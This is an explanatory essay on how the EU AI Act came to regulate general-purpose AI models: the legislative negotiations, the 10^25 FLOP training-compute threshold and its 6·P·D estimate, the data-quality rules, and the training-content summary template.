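# Data rules, capability and training compute in the EU AI Act's treatment of general-purpose AI models

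## What the Act regulates and what training compute is

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. It covers both AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and general-purpose AI models, the trained networks on which companies build many such products. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems. The 2021 draft dealt with uses of AI and had no rules for such models. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a chapter on models, including a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If training takes more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to the most advanced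 models. Extra duties then apply to the model's provider, the person or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name.

### Who made the law, and when

Three institutions make most EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The Council of the EU, which is made up of member state governments, and the elected European Parliament can each amend the draft, and it becomes law only if both accept the same text. They have up to three rounds to agree, but more than 85% of laws pass at the end of the first or the beginning of the second, according to the Council's explainer *The ordinary legislative procedure*.

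Much of the bargaining happens in trilogues, closed meetings where representatives of all three institutions try to agree on one text. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, which grew out of an informal practice in the 1990s. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 of them in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. The negotiators work from a four-column table, with one column for each institution's position and one for the compromise. The Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks. The Council and the Parliament must still formally approve the result. Members of the Parliament can propose amendments at that stage, but they have a strong reason not to, because a successful amendment would force a new negotiation with the Council.

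The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, its file on the law, lists trilogue meetings in June, July, September, October and December 2023. The last one ran for three days and produced the agreement. The Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed in May. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives most of the drafting dates, and the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, adds the exact day of the Parliament's position.

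| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement in trilogue |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |

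### The structure of the Act today

One set of rules in the Act regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses, such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring, are legal but must meet certain requirements. Lighter transparency rules require, for example, that chatbot makers tell people they are talking to a machine. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face no new duties.

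The other body of rules applies to general-purpose AI models whatever their eventual use, and it has two tiers. Under the basic tier, every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, whose providers must also notify the European Commission, test the model (including by deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. This exemption does not apply in the upper tier.

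For the first year, breaches of these duties carried no sanction. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of June 2026, did not change these dates, according to the law firm briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside other products. These requirements, which were the core of the 2021 proposal and include its rules on training data, will therefore apply well after the rules on models, which were drafted later.

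### Parameters, tokens and operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as many numeric values arranged in a certain way. These values are the model's parameters, and training is the process that sets them. Current language models have billions of parameters or more.

Training data for such a model consists mostly of text, which software first cuts into tokens. A token is often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes an early data set of text from web pages, in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

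The model then processes each token in two passes. The forward pass turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies and adds them layer by layer using the model's parameters, and ends with a prediction of the next token. The backward pass starts from the error in that prediction and goes through the layers in reverse, calculating for every parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. The training program then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next batch of text.

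Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Engineers use a nearly identical abbreviation for a chip's speed in operations per second, but the Act's threshold is a total count. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI training chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. It would need about a thousand years to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is why large training runs use thousands of chips at once.

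### Where the formula 6·P·D comes from

A short formula, which Kaplan and colleagues set out in 2020, gives a good estimate of the number of operations from the number of parameters and the number of tokens. A very small layer, with three numbers entering and two leaving, is enough to derive it. Each outgoing number depends on all three incoming ones, so the layer has 3 × 2 = 6 parameters.

In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product is added to a running sum. This takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 12 operations for the layer.

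The backward pass calculates how the error depends on the three incoming numbers and on the six parameters. The first calculation is needed because the incoming numbers came from the previous layer, which has parameters of its own to correct. It uses each of the six parameters again, with one multiplication and one addition each, which takes another 12 operations. For each parameter, the second calculation multiplies an incoming number by an outgoing error and adds the product to a total that builds up over many tokens, which takes 12 more.

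The layer has now cost 36 operations for one token, or six per parameter: two forward and four backward. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, has the same derivation for a layer of any size, with 2n operations for each of the three calculations and 6n in total, where n is the number of parameters. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives the estimate for a whole training run:

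C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the formula for current language models. The European Commission also adopted it in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ("the 2025 Guidelines"), which explain to providers how to estimate their compute.

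Forward passes alone take less compute, about 2 operations per parameter per token. A model needs only forward passes to generate text, including text later used for training. This difference matters for the Act because its threshold applies to cumulative training compute, which includes fine-tuning and some synthetic data generation as well as the main training run.

The 2025 Guidelines contain a worked example for an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

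6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

A single A100 at full speed would need nearly eight years for this. It is still less than 1% of 10^25.

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware rather than from the model, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission applies this method to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With a top speed of about 300 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 10^23 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the two methods typically agree, and differ by a factor of two at most even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

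### What the formula leaves out

The derivation counts only operations that involve parameters. Language models also compare the tokens in a text with one another, a step called attention, and part of that work uses no parameters. The compute this part needs per token rises with the length of the text the model reads at once. It stays small as long as the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the model, is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in that text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models were wide relative to their texts.

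The 2025 Guidelines include this one-twelfth rule but use the total number of parameters instead of the width, which appears to be a mistake. Under the European Commission's wording, a model with a billion parameters would satisfy the condition even with a text of a billion tokens, so the rule excludes practically nothing. The original rule is stricter, requiring a width well above 11,000 for texts of 131,000 tokens.

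The formula's error seems modest so far. Erben and colleagues checked it against a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Most of the model's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. They warn that training mainly on very long texts would require a more detailed calculation.

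A more serious limit is that the formula in this form applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A sparse model, usually built with the mixture-of-experts design, uses only some of its parameters on each token, so the estimate depends on whether P is the total number of parameters or the number active on a given token.

### The data inside the compute count

One of the formula's two variables is the quantity of training data, so a compute threshold is partly a threshold on data. The European Commission treats this as an advantage because the law can set a single threshold instead of separate limits for the size of a model and the size of its training set.

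The drawback is that very different models can have the same training compute. A dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 50 billion parameters reaches it after about 33 trillion. The 2025 Guidelines give the example of a model with 600 million parameters, less than a sixth of the 3.8 billion in the worked example above. Its provider trained it on 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many, so its training compute is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 7.5 × 10^22 for the larger model. The order would be reversed if the limit were on parameters instead.

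D counts the tokens that pass through the model during training, including repeats. Another model in the same list had a training set of 61 billion tokens but went through it 164 times, so its D was about 10 trillion, the same as if it had trained once on 10 trillion tokens of new text. D also does not depend on where the text came from, how accurate it is or whom it represents, which were the properties of data that concerned the Commission when it drafted the Act in 2021.

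## The first position: regulate the use of AI and the data behind it (2021 to 2022)

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI by use, so two companies that had built their products in the same way could have had very different duties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the web page that announced the draft, presents it as a response to the risks of specific uses. For the riskiest uses that remained legal, the draft required makers to train and test their systems on suitable data.

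### Intended purpose

Whether a system counted as high-risk depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intended for it, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft notes that product safety law works the same way. A manufacturer of toys or machinery states what the product is for, checks it against the legal requirements for products of that kind and affixes the CE mark before selling it. Providers of high-risk AI were to do the same.

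Some systems would be high-risk because they were safety components of a product, such as a medical device, that an outside body already had to check. Others would be high-risk because an annex to the draft listed their purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring or asylum decisions. The Commission could add uses to the annex later, but only within areas fixed by the law.

A model that can write, translate and answer questions has no single purpose of this kind. The draft did not exempt such models, but its high-risk duties could apply only once somebody built a product with a stated use. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) observes that this makes general-purpose AI hard to fit into any of the risk categories. One recital said that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies whose products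 the law covered, but recitals explain a law and do not create duties by themselves.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the rules up to the agreement of December 2023, suggests that the Commission thought this was enough because it mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers trained for one task. The Commission assumed that makers of high-risk products would get the information they needed from their suppliers. According to Gstrein and colleagues, with that generation of models, every new task required a new labelled data set and a new model. The company making the product was therefore often close to the data, so a duty on that company could cover the data.

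### Draft Article 10

Article 10 of the draft required three sets of data to meet the same quality criteria. Developers use training data to fit a system's parameters, and validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings that training does not adjust. Testing data provide an independent check before the system goes on sale.

Suppose a firm trains its program for ranking job applicants on a client's past hiring decisions. Paragraph 2 would have required the firm to follow sound practices in collecting, labelling and cleaning the records, and to assess beforehand whether it had enough suitable ones. The firm would also have had to state its assumptions about what the data measure. Here the assumption is that past decisions are a good guide to who can do the job, which is false if the client's managers favoured men. The firm would then have had to examine the data for possible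 biases, identify gaps and work out how to address them.

Paragraph 3 required the data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The data also needed appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom customers would use the system. A firm could meet these requirements by combining several data sets, so that one filled the gaps in another.

Under paragraph 4, the data had to take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use. Gstrein and colleagues cite an example of what can go wrong otherwise, a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did significantly worse on similar scans from another.

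Paragraph 3 was close to impossible to satisfy if taken literally, since any large data set contains some errors. The matching recital used softer wording, under which data sets should be "sufficiently" relevant, representative and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. Lawmakers later softened the article too, and the Act as adopted in 2024 requires data sets to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

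Paragraph 5 contained the exception for sensitive data. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, prohibits most processing of special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, health and religion. But a firm can hardly find out whether its program marks down applicants from an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to it. The draft therefore allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data where this was strictly necessary to monitor, detect and correct bias. It required them to apply safeguards, such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and limits on re-use.

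It is unclear how this exception fitted with the rest of the draft. Another recital warned against reading the law as a legal ground for processing personal data, including the special categories, but paragraph 5 looks very much like one. The AI Omnibus of 2026 has since changed this part of the Act. The opening paragraph of the current text, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, refers to quality criteria in paragraphs 2 to 4 and in a new Article 4a(1), whereas the 2021 draft referred to paragraphs 2 to 5. This suggests that the exception has moved to the new article.

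### Data quality and data protection

In EU law, "data processing" refers to the subject of the GDPR, which governs the processing of personal data with or without AI. Anyone who collects, stores or uses information about identifiable people needs a legal ground for doing so. Describing the 2021 draft as a law focused on data processing would therefore be misleading, despite Article 10. The draft left the GDPR in place, and the European Commission presented the proposal as a complement to it. A firm whose system met every high-risk requirement could still be breaking data protection law.

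Article 10 and the GDPR set different requirements for the same data. A firm that collected CVs with every applicant's consent could still fail Article 10 if nearly all of them came from men, and a firm with a balanced set of CVs could still breach the GDPR if it had copied them from the internet with no legal ground. Article 10 also applied to data that was not about people, such as sensor readings used to train a safety component for a machine.

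The treaty articles that the Commission relied on also fit a product-safety approach. It based the proposal mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the internal market. It invoked Article 16, the basis for data protection law, only for specific rules on personal data, notably the restrictions on police use of remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in public places. Gstrein and colleagues report that civil society groups and some academics criticised the product-safety approach because they wanted more attention to fundamental rights.

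Data quality was one of seven sets of requirements in the draft for high-risk systems. The other six covered risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (grouped as one set). *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment, put high-risk applications at no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications.

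Still, the description is partly right. The European Commission tied the risk of algorithmic discrimination to the design and quality of data sets in particular, and several articles besides Article 10 also dealt with data. A provider's quality management system had to cover data collection, labelling, storage, filtering and retention. Security measures had to address data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to make the model err. The draft set no threshold for a model's size, training compute or capability. Data was the only main ingredient of a trained model for which it set a quality standard. The amount of data mattered only in the assessment that firms had to make before training, where the concern was having too little.

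### The case for regulating uses

Speech recognition illustrates why the Commission began by regulating uses. The same software can set a kitchen timer or help decide which emergency call gets an ambulance first. A single rule for the software would be too strict for the timer or too lax for emergency dispatch. A timer error would mean little more than a burnt dinner, but the draft listed emergency dispatch as high-risk because such systems make decisions in situations critical to life and health.

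The European Commission also considered cost. It compared several options, including mandatory requirements for all AI systems regardless of risk. It preferred binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, because it judged that this kept compliance costs to a minimum. Its 2020 consultation had drawn 1,215 contributions, and most respondents explicitly favoured a risk-based approach. Many also asked for a proportionate and technology-neutral framework.

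A technology-neutral law does not have to be amended whenever a new technique arrives. If it attaches duties to ranking job applicants, for example, they apply whether the program is a simple statistical formula or a language model. Critics later argued that compute thresholds abandoned this neutrality. The 2021 draft was not entirely neutral either, since its definition of AI relied on an annex of named techniques, which the Commission was to keep up to date.

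Article 10 may contain the best argument for this approach, although the Commission did not present it as one. Its central test is whether the data are representative of the relevant population, which depends on the system's intended purpose. For a recruitment program sold to Portuguese hospitals, that population is roughly the people who apply for jobs there, and an inspector could compare the training data with it. But nobody has settled whom the data should represent for a model that might one day rank applicants, tutor children or summarise court files in any member state, so an inspector could not apply the test.

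### What a downstream firm cannot repair

The same article also shows the main weakness of the approach. Suppose the firm with the recruitment program stops training its own model and pays for access to a large language model instead. Under the 2021 draft, the firm would be the provider of a high-risk system, and the data used to train the model would have to meet Article 10. But the firm has never seen those data and cannot check how the supplier collected them, look for gaps or correct labels. The supplier may regard the data and its methods as trade secrets.

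The firm can train the model further on its own examples, if the supplier allows this, or filter the answers. It can also test whether equally qualified men and women get the same ranking, and abandon the product if they do not. These measures help with accuracy and human oversight, but they do not make the original data representative, and any bias that the firm's tests miss will stay in the product. Hundreds of other firms using the same model would each have to find the same flaw themselves, while the supplier could deal with it once.

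By 2023 this reasoning had gained support in the Parliament. Gstrein and colleagues draw on an account by Kai Zenner, who worked for Axel Voss, a member of the Parliament. According to Zenner, the Parliament wanted to consider the whole value chain and have developers address problems such as language bias early, whatever the final application.

Defenders of the use-based approach could reply that the supplier also lacks information, because it does not know what its customers will do with the model, and that customers can demand documentation and buy elsewhere if they do not get it. That reply is weak where a small company faces one of a few large suppliers, and the recital on cooperation would have given the small company little basis for insisting. The objection seems right about the data duties but much less damaging to the others, since a supplier cannot decide, for example, who in a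 hospital's personnel office will review the rankings.

### Three answers from the Council

Member states take turns chairing the Council's work for six months each, and the government holding the presidency drafts the compromise texts. Three successive presidencies took different approaches to general-purpose AI. All three referred to general-purpose AI systems, as the Council did not yet treat models as a separate category.

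Slovenia's text of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), made explicit what the Commission's draft had left implicit. It added to the definition of intended purpose that general-purpose AI systems do not have one. Under a new Article 52a, selling or using such a system would not by itself bring it under the law. Anyone who put the system on the market under their own name for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. These rules applied whether or not the system was open source. The text's examples of general-purpose uses were image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation.

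Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* read this as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act. That is accurate for the original suppliers, whose only remaining duty was again to cooperate "as appropriate". But the Act would have applied to a system once another company gave it a high-risk use. That company would then have had to meet all the other obligations, including the data duties it was least able to fulfil.

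France, which took over the presidency in January 2022, reversed the rule. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c, citing the need to share responsibilities fairly along the value chain. If a general-purpose system might be used as a high-risk system or a component of one, its own provider would have to meet the rules on risk management, data, technical documentation, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and most of the rules on information for users. This would apply even if the provider sold only a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning to customers.

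The French list left out automatic logs and human oversight, which depend heavily on how the final product works and who operates it. The remaining requirements were roughly those a supplier could meet. Suppliers would also have had to give downstream providers the information they needed to comply, with protection for trade secrets. They could have carried out the conformity assessment themselves.

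General-purpose AI has no specific intended purpose, so the French draft treated every reference to intended purpose as a reference to possible high-risk use. This would have drastically changed Article 10, because a provider of a question-answering system would have needed data suited to recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and asylum decisions in every place where somebody might use the system for them. It is hard to see how any provider could have shown this, or how an authority could have checked it.

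Under Article 4c, however, a provider could avoid all these duties by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in the system's instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of a statistically significant trend of misuse also had to take measures against it. It is uncertain how much these conditions would have limited the exemption, because the makers of a very popular system would nearly always have some reason to expect misuse. Micro, small and medium-sized companies were also exempt, so the duties depended partly on the size of the company and not on how widely others used its system.

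Under the Czech presidency, the member states reached a common position on 6 December 2022 by postponing the difficult decision of how to apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems. According to the Council's press release, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), certain requirements would cover these systems, including those built into high-risk products, but would not apply directly. The Commission would first have to specify how they should apply in an implementing act, a legal act that sets out in detail how to apply a law. Before adopting it, the Commission would have to hold a consultation and carry out a detailed impact assessment that considered the value chain, technical feasibility, and developments in the market and the technology.

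Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* notes that earlier Czech drafts already contained the provision, so it was not a last-minute reaction to events. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* attributes the choice to growing differences among the member states, which the implementing act allowed them to leave unsettled. It also points out that providers could still avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. There was a decent technical argument for waiting as well, since the French text had shown that rules written for a known purpose are a bad fit for a system without one. But waiting meant that general-purpose providers would have had no high-risk duties until the Commission finished its work, and the Council set no measure of capability or scale that might have helped the Commission decide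 where to begin.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, on 30 November, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The Council entered the negotiations with Article 4b, its provision on the implementing act. The Parliament was still working on its position, which would put data duties for developers of foundation models in the law itself. In a later negotiating note, the Council said both institutions aimed to distribute responsibilities more fairly along the value chain.

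## The second position: put data and design duties on every foundation model (2023)

ChatGPT did not fit easily into a law about uses because it had no stated purpose. People used it for homework, legal questions and computer code, though no company had built a separate tool for each. OpenAI also sold other firms access to its models for use in their own products. The Parliament concluded that some duties had to start with the model. Its members pointed to the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*). Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* also attributes the changes to the rapid growth of such models since the Council's 2022 text.

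The *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a working draft from April, proposed one remedy, a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of any component, including a foundation model. The supplier would not have to give up its trade secrets. But a contract cannot fix unsuitable training data, and the Parliament also wrote a new Article 28b, which put duties directly on the developers of foundation models. The Parliament adopted the whole text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

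### A definition without a number

Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition of a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* reproduces the separate definition of general-purpose AI systems. The Council's drafts had dealt only with systems. Regulating the model itself, whether or not anyone has built a product on it, is the idea from the Parliament's text that has lasted best.

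"At scale" could have meant a billion tokens or ten trillion. A recital excluded pre-trained models for a narrower set of applications, but the same duties applied to every model that met the definition, with no compute threshold. A general-purpose language model trained with less than 1% of 10^25 FLOP would have been subject to the same duties as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

Training compute appeared elsewhere in the European Parliament's text, in two provisions that did not change what a provider had to do to its model. Providers had to state the computing power and training time when they registered a model in an EU database. A proposed EU AI office would also issue guidelines on which training runs counted as large, so that it could track them.

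Open-source developers had no way out either. The Parliament exempted many free and open-source AI components from the law, but expressly not foundation models.

### Article 28b, duty by duty

The duties applied before a model reached the market, whether the developer sold it alone, built it into a product, offered it online or gave it away.

The first required providers to show, through design, testing and analysis, that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They also had to document the risks they could not remove. The text suggested, but did not require, involving independent experts.

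Under the data duty, providers could use only data sets subject to "appropriate data governance measures". In particular, they had to check whether the sources were suitable, look for possible biases and mitigate them. The duty corresponded to Article 10 of the 2021 draft but did not require data to be representative of the people on whom customers would use the system. The omission made sense because a foundation model has no such population, but it left the duty vague. A developer that had looked for bias and filtered out a few bad sources could have claimed to comply, and an inspector would have had little basis for disagreeing.

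A third duty required developers to achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life. There was no agreed way to measure interpretability, which is how far people can understand why a model gives the answers it does, or corrigibility, which is how readily they can correct the model.

Developers had to follow technical standards for cutting energy use and waste, once such standards existed, and make it possible to measure and log the energy and resources the model consumed. They also had to write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions so that downstream companies could meet their own obligations, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years. The remaining general duties were to set up a quality management system and register the model in the EU database.

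Developers of models for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, had three more duties. They had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against output that broke EU law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of training data protected by copyright. The summary would have been hard to write because copyright arises without registration. Much of the text on the web is therefore protected, and a developer with trillions of tokens of training data cannot readily tell which parts are.

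The law firm Fieldfisher thought that models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if this text had already been in force.

### How providers scored against the draft in June 2023

The day after the vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), which graded ten major providers, each on its flagship model. They found 22 requirements for foundation model providers in the Parliament's text and kept the 12 that outsiders could assess from public information. Three of these concerned data (sources, governance and copyright), two concerned compute and energy, four concerned the model itself, including its risks and test results, and three concerned deployment.

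The draft did not specify what counted as compliance, so the group wrote its own 0-to-4 scale for each requirement, for a maximum of 48 points. The two lead authors scored every provider separately before the whole group settled the final marks. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience research project, came first with 36 points. Among better-known models, PaLM 2 scored 27, GPT-4 scored 25 and Meta's LLaMA scored 21 (Tech Brew, 2023). AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each received less than a quarter of the available points.

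Many providers scored only 0 or 1 on copyrighted data, compute and energy, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing. Few disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data. The draft required providers to explain why they could not mitigate the risks that remained, but none did. In Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), Klyman said the most concerning finding was that providers often did not disclose how well their safeguards worked, because outsiders then could not tell how risky some models were.

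Open and closed developers fell short on different requirements. EleutherAI, which releases its models openly, earned 19 of 20 points on data and compute. Google's PaLM 2, which customers could use only through Google, earned 11 of 12 on deployment. Developers have less control over deployment once they have released a model openly.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that compliance was feasible because a provider that matched the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement would have scored 42 in total. This is a good argument about disclosure, but it hardly answers Fieldfisher's prediction. The group left out ten requirements, including some of the most substantive, and acknowledged that its scores understated the difficulty of complying with all 22.

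These grades measure what companies disclosed in June 2023 against a draft that never became law, and developers have long since replaced the models. The group now notes that the results apply only to that month. According to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), the group engaged extensively with EU legislators in the months after the assessment.

### What survived in the Act

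The final text splits up the Parliament's single list of duties. Some now apply to every general-purpose AI model, some only to models with systemic risk, and some to no general-purpose AI model.

| Duty in the Parliament's text | In the Act today |
|---|---|
| Use only well-governed data; examine and mitigate bias | No such duty for models; the technical documentation must describe the data |
| Identify and reduce risks | Only for models with systemic risk |
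| Reach appropriate levels of safety, cybersecurity, interpretability and so on | Testing and cybersecurity duties only for models with systemic risk |
| Reduce and log energy use | The documentation must state known or estimated energy consumption |
| Document the model and inform downstream companies | Kept, with an exemption for many open-source models |
| Run a quality management system | Dropped for models |
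| Register the model in an EU database | Dropped; providers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
| Summarise copyrighted training data (generative AI only) | Extended to all training content and all general-purpose AI models |

The loss in the first row matters most for the data rules. Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires technical documentation, and Annex XI lists its minimum contents. The provider must describe the data's type and origin, the number of data points, how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and any measures for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Because the duty is only to describe, a provider that did very little about bias could apparently comply by recording that accurately, whereas Article 28b would have required it to act.

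Article 53(1)(b) entitles downstream companies to less information than the authorities receive. Annex XII, which lists that information, covers the type and origin of the data and the curation methods, but has no item on bias. The firm with the recruitment program will therefore still have to meet Article 10 with data that its supplier had no duty to make suitable. For models with systemic risk, the duties to assess and reduce risk might cover some large-scale effects of biased data, but they set no standard for the data itself.

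Open-source developers got much better terms than the Parliament had offered. They need not prepare either set of documentation if their model does not pose systemic risk, its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and they publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. Developers who meet these conditions do not have to publish the training data, and the public summary is the only account of it that they must produce. Article 53 does not require them to record how they looked for bias, even for the authorities.

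Article 28b has no direct counterpart to the copyright policy required by Article 53(1)(c). Since 2019, EU law has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. A newspaper can do this with a machine-readable notice on its site. Providers must have a policy for finding and respecting such reservations. According to a recital, this duty should apply wherever the training took place, though courts may have to decide how far a recital can extend EU copyright law.

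Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. The Parliament's version covered only copyrighted data, and its main practical difficulty was that a provider would have had to work out which texts were protected before describing them. Lawmakers removed this difficulty by extending the summary to all training content. The public summary and the confidential documentation describe the same data, so WSGR Data Advisor advises providers to check that the two are consistent.

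### What the summary template requires

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sets the form of the summary. Its 2024 consultation drew more than 430 responses. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) appeared on 24 July, nine days before the duty took effect. It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and requires more detail for some sources than others.

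| Source of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Free public data sets | Name and link for each large one (over 3% of the public data of its kind); a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio, video or something else |
| Other private data sets | Names only if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
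| Web pages that the provider scraped | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether the provider trained on prompts or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Text or images generated by AI | Names of the models that produced them if these are on the market; information about any others |

Providers must also describe how they respected reservations of rights and what they did to remove illegal content.

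The quantities are very coarse. For text, a provider chooses between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A provider that trained on 17 trillion tokens would tick the same box as one that trained on 33 trillion, and nobody could calculate their training compute from the summaries. The number of operations belongs in the technical documentation, which the public does not see.

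The domain list also leaves out many sites. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public data set, so a developer that relies on it has to name the archive but not the sites inside it. A developer that scraped a million domains itself would list the top 10% by amount of content, or 100,000 domains. A small or medium-sized company lists 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. An illustrator with a few dozen pictures on a personal site will probably not appear on either list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

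A little of the concern about bias remains. Providers must describe the languages in the data, especially official EU languages, but they need to mention demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available, relevant and feasible to provide. The Commission suggests that downstream companies can use such details to assess how diverse the data are and take countermeasures. Knowing that a model was trained on a lot of Portuguese text would help the firm with the recruitment program only a little.

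### Too little disclosure or too much

Rights holders had wanted far more. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* joins other media and creative groups in opposing the template, arguing that the duty was supposed to make copyright enforceable. CSPLA (2024), a report from the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, had already argued that the Act did not rule out a list of the protected works used in training.

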